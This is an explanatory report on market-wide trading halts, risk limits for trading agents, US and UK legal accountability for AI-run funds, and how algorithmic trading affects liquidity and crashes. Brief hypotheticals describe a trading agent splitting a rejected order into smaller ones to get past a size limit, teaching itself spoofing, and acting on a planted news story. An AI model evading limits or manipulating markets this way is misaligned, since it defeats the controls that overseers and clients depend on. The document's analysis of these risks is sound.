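Market-wide halts apply when investors sell across the whole market, which price bands on single shares cannot prevent. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, all US stock trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and the market closes for the day at 20%. The 7% and 13% halts don't apply from 3:25 p.m. onwards, close to the closing auction.

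The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, during the pandemic crash. On March 16, the index fell further after the halt and closed down 12%. On March 18, it recovered some of its losses and closed down about 5%. The halts gave traders time to think, but whether the index then recovered depended on what they concluded.

These rules use a calculated index, which can differ from current trading prices. They also are not triggered when a small group of shares crashes while the rest of the market is calm.

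### August 24, 2015

Both weaknesses of an index-based halt and some weaknesses of single-share pauses appeared on one morning. The largest ETF that tracks the S&P 500 opened 5.2% below its previous close and was down 7.8% by 9:35, according to a summary of SEC staff research in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. But the official index never showed a fall of more than 5.2%, so the 7% halt did not take effect.

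The index used prices from each company's home exchange. By 9:35, only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange had begun trading there, so the index still used Friday's closing prices for the others. If a third of an index by weight is still counted at old prices and the rest is down 8%, the index shows a fall of only 5.3%.

By 9:40 the ETF had risen above its opening price. A halt at 7% could therefore have kept some investors from selling near the low, or delayed the recovery by 15 minutes.

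On August 24, 2015, the system for single shares caused 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 ETFs and similar products, while about 80% of such products had none. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) found that the quarter of ETFs with the largest jumps in volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. For drops in the number of shares on offer in the order book, the ratio was five. ETFs that closely followed the S&P 500 were especially likely to pause, even after Gerig and Murphy allowed for volume and liquidity.

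Size and normal trading volume didn't predict which ETFs would pause. A fund that uses normal liquidity to decide how much of an ETF it can safely hold may therefore get little warning of a morning like this.

Pauses may have prolonged the disorder. Eric Noll, then head of the broker Convergex, told an SEC committee that market makers often stayed out of the auctions that reopened trading, according to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*. An auction with few buyers can produce another bad price and another pause. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes a complaint that five minutes was too short for the underlying markets to settle, so trading in some shares and ETFs quickly halted again.

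The bands also failed to trigger pauses during some large falls. Shares in six of the 41 largest companies fell more than 20% below their previous close, but trading paused in only one of them. At the time, the bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading, a rule the exchanges have since changed.

### Whether price bands work

The most favourable evidence comes from *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility* (2017), by the SEC researchers Hughes, Ritter and Zhang. They counted large price moves that quickly reversed, a sign that a shortage of orders rather than news had moved the price. These reversals were less common with the bands than before any single-share halts existed. The comparison with the simpler halts used from 2010 to 2013 was less clear, and its results depended on the method. The exchanges cited this research when they asked to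 make the bands permanent, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019).

Comparing results over time can easily make the bands seem responsible for changes that would have happened anyway. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, used cancelled trades as a measure of obvious errors and found that they became rarer in all shares during the first phase, when only the largest shares and some ETFs had bands. Something other than the bands must have caused at least part of the decline. In the second phase, when the bands covered the whole market, cancellations were more frequent than under the older halts.

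Moise and Flaherty also found fewer pauses in shares of large companies than under the older halts, but more in those of smaller companies. After a pause, prices tended to move back inside the bands that had applied before it. The pause may have given buyers time to arrive, or the price might have recovered just as quickly without one. To tell which, researchers would need to compare paused shares with similar ones that fell as far but kept trading, and the bands prevent such cases.

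Some trading pauses resulted from a poor reference price. The exchanges later changed how they set the day's first reference price for shares that don't trade in the opening auction, and pauses fell by more than 75%, according to a study listed by the SEC.

### The rush to sell before a halt

Economists have long objected that halts may cause the selling they are meant to stop. Suppose the S&P 500 is down 6.5%, and an investor who planned to sell $5 million of shares over the afternoon sells them all at once for fear of a halt. If enough others do the same, the index falls 7%, triggering a halt, when it might otherwise have fallen only 6.6%. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modeled this effect in 1994, and researchers often call it the magnet effect.

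China's experience in January 2016 fits the theory. Its new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index and closed the market for the day at 7%. On January 7, the market fell 5% within minutes, reopened after the break, and reached the 7% limit almost at once. Regulators suspended the rules that evening, after four days. The second threshold was so close to the first that anyone who hesitated after the break risked being unable to sell until the next day. The US thresholds are six and seven percentage points apart, which gives investors less reason to rush. However, Chinese shares were already falling sharply for other reasons, so the episode doesn't prove that the rules caused the second fall.

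A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded in 2021 that the four US trading halts of March 2020 had calmed the market without causing harm. Exchanges write the halt rules, so they were partly judging their own work, and four halts in ten days are a small sample. The evidence for keeping the US thresholds well apart is stronger than the evidence for setting them at any particular percentages.

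### Agents whose orders all look normal

A trading agent that makes a few decisions an hour can do a lot of damage without triggering most of these controls. Its orders may be small, sensibly priced and different enough to pass a check for duplicates. If it trades shares of large companies slowly, it will rarely move their prices far enough to reach a price band.

Limits on the combined size of many orders can catch errors that limits on single orders miss. Suppose an agent misreads a news story and buys $20,000 of one company's shares every minute. A limit of $100,000 per order will never stop it, and by the end of the trading day it will have bought $7.8 million. A $1 million limit on the total position will stop it after 50 minutes. Limits on totals also work better if the agent responds to a rejected $1 million order by splitting it into eleven smaller ones, as it might reasonably do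 to complete its task.

Brokers can look for suspicious patterns too. FINRA's guidance page for brokers, *Market Access Rule*, refers to supervisory reviews for potentially manipulative trading. An agent might repeatedly place buy orders, sell as other traders raise their prices, and then cancel its own bids. Each order could look legitimate on its own, but the sequence could suggest spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them in order to mislead other traders. The review usually comes after the trades, so it may only prevent the agent from repeating the sequence.

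A daily loss limit can also fail to catch gradual losses. An agent that loses 0.3% of a fund's money every day will never reach a daily limit of 2%, but it will have lost about 17% after 63 trading days, or roughly three months. A limit of 10% on the total fall from the fund's highest value would stop it after about seven weeks. People have plenty of time to investigate losses this slow, and they could start long before the 10% limit if the software alerted them at 3% or 5%.

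## Who is legally answerable for an automated fund

Under US law, the firm that manages a fund, called an investment adviser, is legally responsible for the fund's trades, whether a person or a model chose them. A model is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, fine it or ban it from the industry. No US rule requires a person to approve an adviser's trades. Regulators instead ask whether the adviser took reasonable care over the model and told its clients the truth about it.

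### What an adviser owes its clients

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes every adviser a fiduciary, which means that it must act in its clients' best interest. In a 2019 interpretation, the SEC divided this into a duty of care, which covers the quality of the advice, and a duty of loyalty, which covers conflicts of interest. More specific requirements apply to registered advisers. The last column below applies them to a fund run by a model:

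| Requirement | What the adviser must do | For a fund run by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Adopt written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, review them yearly and appoint a compliance chief | Set rules for who may change a live model and how the firm tests it |
| Supervision | Reasonably supervise its staff | Check the work of the people who build and adjust models |
| Records | Keep records of orders and other business, mostly for five years | Be able to show which model and settings produced an order |
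| Marketing | Make no misleading claims and have a reasonable basis for factual ones | Have evidence that the fund uses AI as advertised |

These duties concern how the adviser behaves, so a loss alone doesn't breach them. An adviser whose model loses 15% in a quarter has a good defence if it tested the model properly, explained the risks and kept watching the results. But it could be in breach if a researcher had warned that a data feed was wrong and nobody looked into it.

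Carelessness can be enough for a breach of fiduciary duty, but market manipulation generally requires intent or something close to it. In 2014, the SEC penalized Athena Capital Research, a high-frequency trading firm, for using an algorithm to push closing prices, and could quote staff emails about the scheme. If a trading agent taught itself spoofing, there might be no such emails. The SEC could still ask why the firm's tests and monitoring had missed the behaviour.

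A federal appeals court held in 2006 that a hedge fund's adviser owes its fiduciary duty to the fund, not to each investor. A separate rule forbids the adviser from deceiving investors. An adviser that runs only private funds and manages less than $150 million in the US doesn't have to register and is exempt from most of the requirements in the table, but the fiduciary duty and the ban on fraud still apply. Some AI-run start-ups are probably in this group.

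Renting a model does not pass these duties to its developer. Most firms in the UK survey relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances about AI systems. Relying on such assurances would be a weak defence for a US adviser whose rented model had changed without notice.

### A name on each order

The SEC's record-keeping rule comes closest to requiring a person's involvement in each trade. For each order, a registered adviser must keep a memorandum that names the person at the firm who recommended the trade and the person who placed it. The rule was written in the early 1960s on the assumption that people do both, but it doesn't require either of them to review the trade first. A fund whose model sends 10,000 orders a day might enter the same manager's name on all of them.

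It is also unclear how much of a trading agent's work counts as a record. An agent may produce prompts, search results and pages of reasoning before it places one order. Troutman Pepper Locke's *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks for Investment Advisers* (2026) reports that two trade associations for funds and advisers asked the SEC in May 2026 to modernize the recordkeeping rule, citing the amount and variety of data that AI generates. Keeping less would save money, but an adviser that has deleted an agent's inputs will struggle to show later that it had a reasonable basis for the trade.

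FINRA requires the people mainly responsible for designing or substantially changing a broker's trading algorithm to pass an exam and register. This makes particular people accountable for the program, though they don't approve its orders. The rule doesn't cover advisers.

Some public statements make the law sound stricter than it is. No SEC rule requires a person to review everything a firm creates with AI, although a compliance lawyer quoted in Randall's *SEC scrutiny pushes advisors to vet AI tools before examiners ask* (2026) says the SEC requires it. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports a January speech on how funds vote at shareholder meetings by Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees advisers. He said that AI able to carry out its own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgement, but an official's speech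 is not legally binding.

### Two Sigma's unlocked models

The most important US case about a model-driven manager ended in January 2025, when Two Sigma settled with the SEC. The firm kept some settings of its live models in a database that many employees could edit. According to the SEC (2025), employees recognized the weakness in or before March 2019, but Two Sigma did not deal with it until August 2023.

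Meanwhile, starting in late 2021, one researcher changed settings without permission in more than a dozen models that the firm's committees had approved. The funds then traded on the unapproved settings.

The altered settings controlled how far a model's forecasts had to differ from those of the firm's other models. Lowering them made the funds bet more heavily on signals they were already using. For instance, if two models' forecasts each justify buying $10 million of the same share based on the same signal, a fund that treats the forecasts as independent may buy $20 million when it should buy about $10 million.

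Some client funds and accounts earned about $165 million less than they would have with the approved settings, while others earned over $400 million more. The net gain did not excuse Two Sigma, because an adviser owes its duty to each client separately and can't offset one client's loss with another's gain. The firm repaid the $165 million during the investigation.

It also agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC charged it with breaching its fiduciary duties, failing to adopt suitable policies and failing to supervise the researcher. Part of the $90 million was for an unrelated violation involving what departing employees had to sign about complaints to regulators. In September 2025, federal prosecutors charged the researcher with fraud for allegedly changing the models to earn higher pay.

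The models worked as configured, but Two Sigma failed to control people's access to them. Requiring a manager to approve every trade would probably not have helped, since the extra purchases were of ordinary shares in plausible amounts. Ordinary software controls would have suited the problem better. Two Sigma could have let only a few people edit live settings and required a second person to confirm each change, a check that Knight Capital lacked when it installed its faulty code. A program that compared the live settings with the approved ones every night would have found the first change within a day.

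The SEC could bring this case under existing duties, without a rule about AI. Those duties were enough to punish the firm and compensate clients, but they had not made the firm act on its own employees' warnings. The weakness had existed for more than four years before the firm fixed it, and the penalty came 17 months after that.

### Claiming more AI than there is

The SEC has also penalized advisers for exaggerating what their technology does. In March 2024 it settled its first two cases of this kind, against Delphia and Global Predictions, for a combined $400,000.

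Delphia, a Toronto firm, falsely told the public between 2019 and 2023 that it used its clients' data, such as their spending and social media activity, to help its AI pick investments. It admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not done so and corrected some of its statements, but kept making similar claims. It paid $225,000.

Global Predictions, of San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts. The SEC found that the firm could not back up these claims, and the firm paid $175,000.

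Two Sigma's penalty was 225 times as large as these two combined, but the difference is weak evidence of how seriously the SEC takes false claims. The other two firms were small, and the SEC didn't accuse them of losing clients' money through a faulty model.

Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's enforcement chief named two kinds of AI-related fraud the agency is looking for, one of which is companies' failure to disclose their use of AI properly. The marketing rule would also apply to a fund that exaggerated the role of its people. If a brochure promises that a manager reviews every trade, but the manager approves 3,000 at a time with one click, the fund could have trouble defending that claim.

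### The rule the SEC dropped

In July 2023, under Gary Gensler, the SEC proposed a rule on what it called predictive data analytics, which included almost any technology that a broker or adviser might use to predict or guide investors' behaviour or investment results. According to The Wealth Advisor, firms would have needed a formal process for finding conflicts of interest in the technology. If a tool put the firm's interests ahead of its clients', the firm would have had to remove the conflict or neutralize its effect.

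A typical target was a trading app whose software learns which notifications make customers trade more, when the broker earns money on every trade. Today a firm can often deal with a conflict by disclosing it and getting the client's consent. Under the proposal, that would not have been enough for these technologies, on the theory that customers can't meaningfully consent to an influence they don't notice. Opponents replied that the definition was broad enough to cover spreadsheets and simple calculators, and that firms would give up useful tools rather than examine each one.

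The proposed rule addressed conflicts of interest, so it would have done little about a model that is wrong. If a fund's program makes bad trades and the manager loses money along with the clients, there is no conflict. The rule also would not have required anyone to approve trades. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, along with 13 other unfinished proposals from Gensler's time, so advisers still work under the older duties.

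### When the customer brings the agent

In May 2026 Robinhood, a large retail broker, began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts. Miczulski reports in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* that less than a month later, lawmakers were asking who would pay if an agent went wrong. Foster and Sherman (2026), senior Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, and five colleagues sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions on June 23 and requested written answers by July 31.

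The letter points out that brokers offering this service disclaim nearly all responsibility for the agents, stating in their terms that they don't supervise, monitor, recommend or audit them. It asks whether these disclaimers release brokers from any of their usual duties, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. It also asks about limits on funds and order sizes, agents that act on false or planted information, and the danger that similar agents will trade alike.

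The questions about responsibility are the hardest, because in this arrangement there may be no adviser. Imagine a customer who tells an agent to invest $20,000 cautiously. The agent finds a fake news story that someone has planted online, buys a nearly worthless share and loses $12,000. Each of the others involved has an argument for not paying:

- **The broker** received a valid order from software that the customer had authorized, and the order was small enough to pass its automatic checks. Its duty to act in a retail customer's best interest applies when it makes a recommendation, and it says it made none.
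- **The developer** can say that it sells general-purpose software. US law defines an adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for pay, with an exception for publishers of impersonal advice. An agent that trades one person's account is not very much like a newspaper, but no court appears to have decided whether its developer is an adviser.

As things stand, the customer would probably bear the loss. If a fund's agent had made the same purchase, the fund's investors would also bear the loss at first, but the fund's adviser would have had a legal duty to guard against planted stories.

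In May, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins had already stated the general principle that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026), a blog post, argues, fairly, that this settles the easy case, in which a broker builds the agent itself, but leaves open who has "deployed" an agent that a customer connects. The post also reported that the SEC had published no reply to the letter by August 13, two weeks after the deadline. The committee's Democrats are in the minority and can't compel an answer.

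### US policy since the letter

Other parts of the government have mostly gathered information and offered guidance. The Treasury published a framework for managing AI risks at financial firms in February 2026. The CFTC, which also oversees many quantitative funds because they trade futures, set up a task force in March that covers AI, among other subjects. In June Senator Mark Warner (2026) urged the Treasury to bring interested parties together to clarify how financial firms may use AI agents. He argued that the lack of clarity was holding back innovation and putting firms and their customers at risk.

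The SEC's most concrete step is its list of examination priorities for the year that began in October, which includes advisers' fiduciary obligations, their compliance programs and "super intelligence" (SEC, 2026). Hunter (2026) explains in *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities* that an executive order of September 29 directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as the term for artificial intelligence.

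Examiners will check whether firms' use of AI fits their existing duties, and they can refer what they find to the enforcement division. The list creates no new obligations, but it affects what firms do in practice. Randall reports that about 72% of advisers in a 2026 compliance survey had increased their testing of AI, the largest rise for any topic. Law firms also see the emphasis shifting since last year from what financial firms say about their own AI to how they protect themselves against AI used by others, for example to fake a voicemail from the chief executive ordering a payment.

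The SEC looks unlikely to adopt a new rule on trading agents soon. Commissioner Hester Peirce left in October, and the two remaining members, Atkins and Mark Uyeda, are both Republicans, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026). Atkins has said that the SEC will not tell firms which models to use.

### Are the old rules enough?

Atkins argues that the rules should stay technology-neutral because a rule written around today's AI models would soon be out of date. He sees AI as the latest in a line of tools, beginning with the telegraph, that each seemed at first to need entirely new safeguards. He cites the electronic trading systems of the 1990s, which the SEC allowed to develop under case-by-case permissions before it wrote a regulation for them. He concedes that opaque models make it harder to see how a decision was made, and that errors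 could spread quickly if many firms use the same tools.

Quantitative funds are some evidence for his view, since they have operated for decades without a rulebook of their own. Daly said in February that the industry had dealt with concerns about its models through disclosure and accepted compliance practices, according to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026). He also said that worries about liability were slowing the adoption of AI. That observation could support either side, because a clear rule might reduce those worries.

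British regulators also rely mostly on technology-neutral rules, but they hold named individuals accountable under them. Under the UK's senior managers regime, a bank or large investment firm must name an executive for each main area of its business. Regulators can penalize that executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area. Because the executive answers for the system as a whole, this avoids arguments about whether anyone was "in the loop" for a given trade. The SEC can also charge individual supervisors, but it usually has to work out afterwards who they were.

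The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. In finance, its list covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not trading.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, is less confident than Atkins that neutral rules will last. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in Portugal on June 30, Breeden (2026) said that existing frameworks were not designed with autonomous agents in mind. She said that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements might be necessary. A fund making thousands of decisions a day would need many reviewers to check them all, which supports her doubt about relying on human review.

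She did not propose a rule, and said that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Her main concern was that many agents could respond alike to the same event and make a market fall worse. The Bank is running simulations with other authorities to find out which designs do this. US advisers' duties don't address that danger, because advisers owe them to their clients, not to the market. Many advisers could each act carefully and in their clients' interest while selling the same shares at the same time.

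One of two possible remedies Breeden raised is to build public policy aims into agents' objectives. In the imaginary fund's formula, that could mean subtracting a penalty for selling into a falling market. But the penalty would cost the fund's clients money whenever selling was the right decision. A US adviser would find that hard to reconcile with its duty to clients unless a rule required the penalty or the clients had agreed to it.

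The other is a market-wide guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Existing market-wide halts stop everyone, whatever the cause. A guardrail aimed only at AI would have to identify which orders came from AI. US share orders carry no public tag showing this, and CME's tag for automated futures orders doesn't distinguish AI from other automation. Someone would also have to decide, while prices were still falling, that the models were at fault, and firms stopped by mistake would want to know who was liable for their losses.

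International work is at an earlier stage. The Financial Stability Board, a group of financial authorities from the largest economies, opened a consultation on June 10 on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. Its recommendations have no legal force unless national regulators adopt them. In November, the Bank of England called for safeguards that increase with an agent's authority, but this is only a general principle. For example, an agent that summarizes company reports would need little supervision, while one with permission to trade would need strict limits.

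## What machine trading does to liquidity, prices and losses

On ordinary days, automation has made US shares cheaper to trade and their prices quicker to reflect news, though it may also have made research into companies less worthwhile. On a few bad days, selling by some programs has triggered more selling by others, or programs have stopped trading when other traders needed them. Quantitative funds' large losses, including those of 2025 and 2026, had more to do with leverage and crowding, in which many funds hold similar positions and one fund's selling hurts the others.

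### Spreads on ordinary days

Spreads fell as computers took over trading in the early 2000s, but other things changed at the same time. In 2001, for example, US exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar, which cut the smallest possible spread from 6.25 cents to 1 cent.

*Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) uses a staged change at the New York Stock Exchange to isolate the effect of algorithms. Until 2003, the exchange's specialists, the dealers it appointed to run trading in each share, published new best prices by hand. Early that year the exchange began introducing "autoquote", software that published an update whenever the order book changed. It converted shares in stages, so the researchers could compare converted shares with those still waiting.

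Message traffic, a sign of algorithmic trading, rose after shares converted to quicker updates, which help programs more than people. Spreads also narrowed for large companies. This is good evidence that algorithms caused the improvement and didn't just move into shares that were already easy to trade. The effect on smaller companies was much less clear.

The cost of a trade has two parts:

effective half-spread = realized half-spread + price impact

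Suppose a fund buys at $50.01 when the midpoint is $49.995, and five minutes later the midpoint is $50.005. The fund paid 1.5 cents above the midpoint. The seller lost one cent of that to adverse selection, measured as price impact, and kept the other half cent. For large companies, Hendershott and colleagues found that adverse selection fell under autoquote, presumably because market makers could revise an outdated quote before anyone traded against it. The part sellers kept rose for a while, so the first firms with good programs probably kept some of the savings until rivals caught up.

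The study measures the switch from slow updates to fast ones, and making fast updates faster may help much less. In 2012, a regulatory change in Canada made sending many orders more expensive, and HFT firms cut back. Korajczyk and Murphy (2019) found that spreads on Canadian shares then widened, but large institutional trades moved prices less. They concluded that HFT lowers costs for small traders without special information and raises them for large traders who have it. A pension fund buying 500,000 shares may therefore not gain from HFT, although a retail investor buying 20 does.

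### Research and prices

If large, well-informed trades become more expensive, research becomes less profitable. Suppose the pension fund spends $300,000 on research and concludes that a $50 share is worth $51. If it buys 500,000 shares at an average of $50.04, it expects to gain $480,000, or $180,000 after paying for the research. But if fast programs detect the buying and drive the average price up to $50.45, the expected gain falls to $275,000, which is $25,000 less than the research cost.

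*Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (Weller, 2018) looked for this effect in 54,879 stock-quarters, each covering one company for three months. The study measures how much of a price move comes before a company publishes its results and how much comes at publication. If a share rises from $50 to $55 over the month before the announcement and the days around it, and $3 of the rise comes at the announcement, then 60% of the information reached the price only at publication. For each one-standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading, prices contained 9% to 13% less information ahead of scheduled announcements.

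Weller's measures of algorithmic trading, like those described earlier, also pick up the execution algorithms of funds that do research. Companies whose shares are heavily traded by algorithms may differ from others in ways the study could not fully control for.

Other findings on market prices are more positive. Bai, Philippon and Savov (2016) found that, since 1960, the share prices of S&P 500 companies had become better at predicting earnings several years ahead. But so much else changed over those decades that this is weak evidence about the effect of algorithms. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014) found that HFT firms trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary ones. This doesn't contradict Weller, because the firms anticipate changes only seconds ahead, and prices can adjust faster to news even while fewer people look for unpublished information.

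Much of the benefit of knowing a company's results early goes to the trader who knows them. But if the share price reflects those results a month later than it could have, the company may also lose, because managers may learn from the price when they decide whether to build a factory. Yan (2019), in a doctoral thesis at Duke University, found that companies' investment responded less to share prices when algorithmic trading was high, and that their operating performance then deteriorated. If algorithms caused this, the harm extends well beyond traders. One thesis is not enough to establish that they did, because algorithms might simply trade more in companies whose business is already changing.

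### The crash of May 6, 2010

The most detailed account of an automated market failing is the official report on the "flash crash", *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC. Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. By early afternoon, unfilled buy orders for the E-mini, the main S&P 500 futures contract, had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

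At 2:32 p.m. a fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis worth $4.1 billion to protect its shares against a fall. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader could have negotiated a block trade, given the order to a broker to manage or handled it personally. The trader chose an algorithm that sold 9% of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of this size by the same company, with people and several algorithms watching the price, had taken more than five hours.

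HFT firms bought many of the first contracts, but they don't hold positions for long. At about 2:41 they began to sell too, and for several minutes they mostly traded with each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined position. The algorithm used volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb, so it sold faster.

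Some arithmetic shows why a target based on volume can go wrong. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and fast traders resell each contract from the algorithm *k* times. The algorithm's steady selling rate per minute is then:

0.09 × 10,000 ÷ (1 − 0.09 × (1 + *k*))

With no reselling, that is 989 contracts. If fast traders resell each contract five times, it is 1,957. Above about ten resales, there is no steady rate, and the algorithm's sales grow every minute until something interrupts them. The real market was more complicated, since fast traders also resold other people's contracts, but a minimum price on the order would have prevented this growth in sales.

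By 2:45, the buy orders in the E-mini book were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price had fallen about 3% in four minutes and then dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28, an automatic control at the CME exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the E-mini began to recover even though the fund company's algorithm kept selling for about five more minutes.

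The worst disruption in shares came next. Many market makers' programs had stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and their staff had to decide whether the data were right and how much more risk to take. Some widened their spreads, and many withdrew. Wholesalers sent retail orders they would normally have filled themselves to the exchanges, where the only bids available for some were placeholders of a penny. Most prices were back to reasonable levels by 3:00 p.m. Exchanges and FINRA later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

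One lesson in the official report is that high trading volume is not necessarily a reliable sign of liquidity. In the half-minute when trading was most frantic, a real investor would have found hardly any buyers.

### What caused it

CME disputed the emphasis on the single large order. The exchange said in October 2010 that the order made up less than 9% of volume while it was running, and that more than half of it traded while prices were recovering. But much of the volume was HFT firms trading with one another, so 9% is a poor measure of the order's importance. According to the official report, long-term sellers had net sales of over 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and the pause, about 35,000 of them from the algorithm. CME also had a commercial interest in the reputation of its largest share index future.

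Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records that identify each trader's account and found that HFT firms did not start the 2010 Flash Crash and traded much as they did on other days. However, their usual practice of closing positions quickly made the fall worse. Investors who relied on them as market makers would have been disappointed, but the firms had never agreed to hold large losing positions.

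In 2015 US authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. His program had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, at times amounting to a fifth or more of the sell orders in the E-mini book. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016. But the program was off by about 2:41, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar tactics on many days without a crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) concluded that his spoofing was very unlikely to have caused the crash. They put more weight on the large order and the poor state of the market when it arrived.

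The best-supported explanation combines nervous traders, a badly designed order and market makers that could stop trading at any moment. People made the first important mistake by choosing an algorithm with no price limit, but only programs could have carried out the order so fast.

### How leverage forces funds to sell

A fund's own losses can also force it to sell, whether a model or a person chose its holdings. Suppose a fund has $100 of capital and $400 of positions, so its leverage is 4. Prices fall by 2%. The positions are now worth $392 and the capital is $92, which raises leverage to 4.26. To return to 4, the fund may hold only 4 × $92 = $368, so it must sell $24 of shares. In general:

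required sale = capital × leverage × (leverage − 1) × fall in prices

The required sale rises much faster than leverage. For a fund that starts with $100 of capital and wants to keep its leverage constant, a 2% fall has these effects:

| Leverage | Positions before the fall | Capital after the fall | Shares to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $98 | $0 |
| 2 | $200 | $96 | $4 |
| 4 | $400 | $92 | $24 |
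| 8 | $800 | $84 | $112 |

Sales by one small fund hardly affect prices. But if ten funds with leverage of 4 each hold $400 million of the same shares, a 2% fall in prices forces them to sell $240 million between them to restore that leverage. If those sales lower prices by another 1%, the funds must sell again, by a little under half as much, and so on. In total, prices fall by about 3.8% instead of 2%, and each fund loses about 14.5% of its capital instead of 8%, not counting what it loses by selling at poor prices. If each round of selling lowered prices by more than the fall that prompted it, the process would continue until new buyers arrived or the funds ran out of shares.

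The calculation also applies to market-neutral funds, which seem to carry no market risk. Such a fund might own $200 of shares and be short another $200, so that its gains and losses from market-wide moves offset each other. To cut its positions, it has to sell the shares it owns and buy back those it has shorted. This lowers the prices of the first group and raises those of the second, so the fund and others with similar positions lose on both, even though the market as a whole may barely move.

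### August 2007

Quantitative funds suffered large losses in the second week of August 2007. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports that some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds had lost 5% to 30% for the month to date. A Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. Much of the loss occurred on Tuesday and Wednesday, August 7 and 8, when the overall stock market moved little and other kinds of hedge fund reported no large losses.

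Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple strategy that such funds might resemble. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better, in proportion to the difference:

*wᵢ* = −(1/*N*) × (*Rᵢ* − *Rₘ*)

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of share *i*, *N* is the number of shares, *Rᵢ* is the share's return the day before and *Rₘ* is the average return. If three shares returned +3%, 0% and −3%, a trader using the strategy shorts the first, ignores the second and buys the third, expecting part of the difference to reverse.

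The strategy's results that week follow. The last column shows what would have happened to $100 in a fund with leverage of 8, which means $4 of shares owned and $4 shorted for each dollar of capital:

| Date in August 2007 | Return with leverage of 2 | Return with leverage of 8 | Value of $100 with leverage of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | $95.36 |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | $84.56 |
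| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | $74.89 |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | $92.62 |

A fund that did nothing would have ended the week down about 7%. One that halved its positions on Thursday evening would have lost about 16%, because it would have missed half of Friday's rebound. Many real funds cut their positions during the week. Each had good reason to, since lenders could demand repayment and nobody knew on Thursday that the losses were about to stop, but together the cuts made the losses worse.

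Khandani and Lo believe that the rapid sale of one or more large market-neutral portfolios started the fall. The seller may have been a fund or a bank's trading desk that needed cash because of losses on mortgages or other credit. The rebound fits this explanation well, since prices would have had little reason to return if the models had been wrong about the companies.

Leverage had also been rising because the strategy had become less profitable. According to Khandani and Lo, the simulated strategy's average daily return fell to 0.13% in 2006 as more money went into trading on the same small price differences. Managers borrowed more to keep offering the returns investors expected, which made their funds more sensitive to a shock just as more funds came to hold the same positions.

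David Viniar, then Goldman Sachs's finance chief, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, even one such day would not be expected in the life of the universe. More likely, the risk models were based on how far prices usually moved and left out how far they would move if all the funds with the same portfolio sold it at once.

Khandani and Lo (2011), in *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, returned to the subject with transaction data. They found signs of trouble as early as July, and a simulated market-making strategy also lost money that week in August. They inferred that market makers withdrew capital from August 8, which left even fewer buyers for the funds that had to sell. The evidence is still indirect. Lo also ran a quantitative investment firm, AlphaSimplex, so he had some interest in concluding that the models had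 not failed. But other explanations do not easily explain why the losses were concentrated in one kind of fund or why there was a rebound on Friday.

### Quantitative funds in 2025
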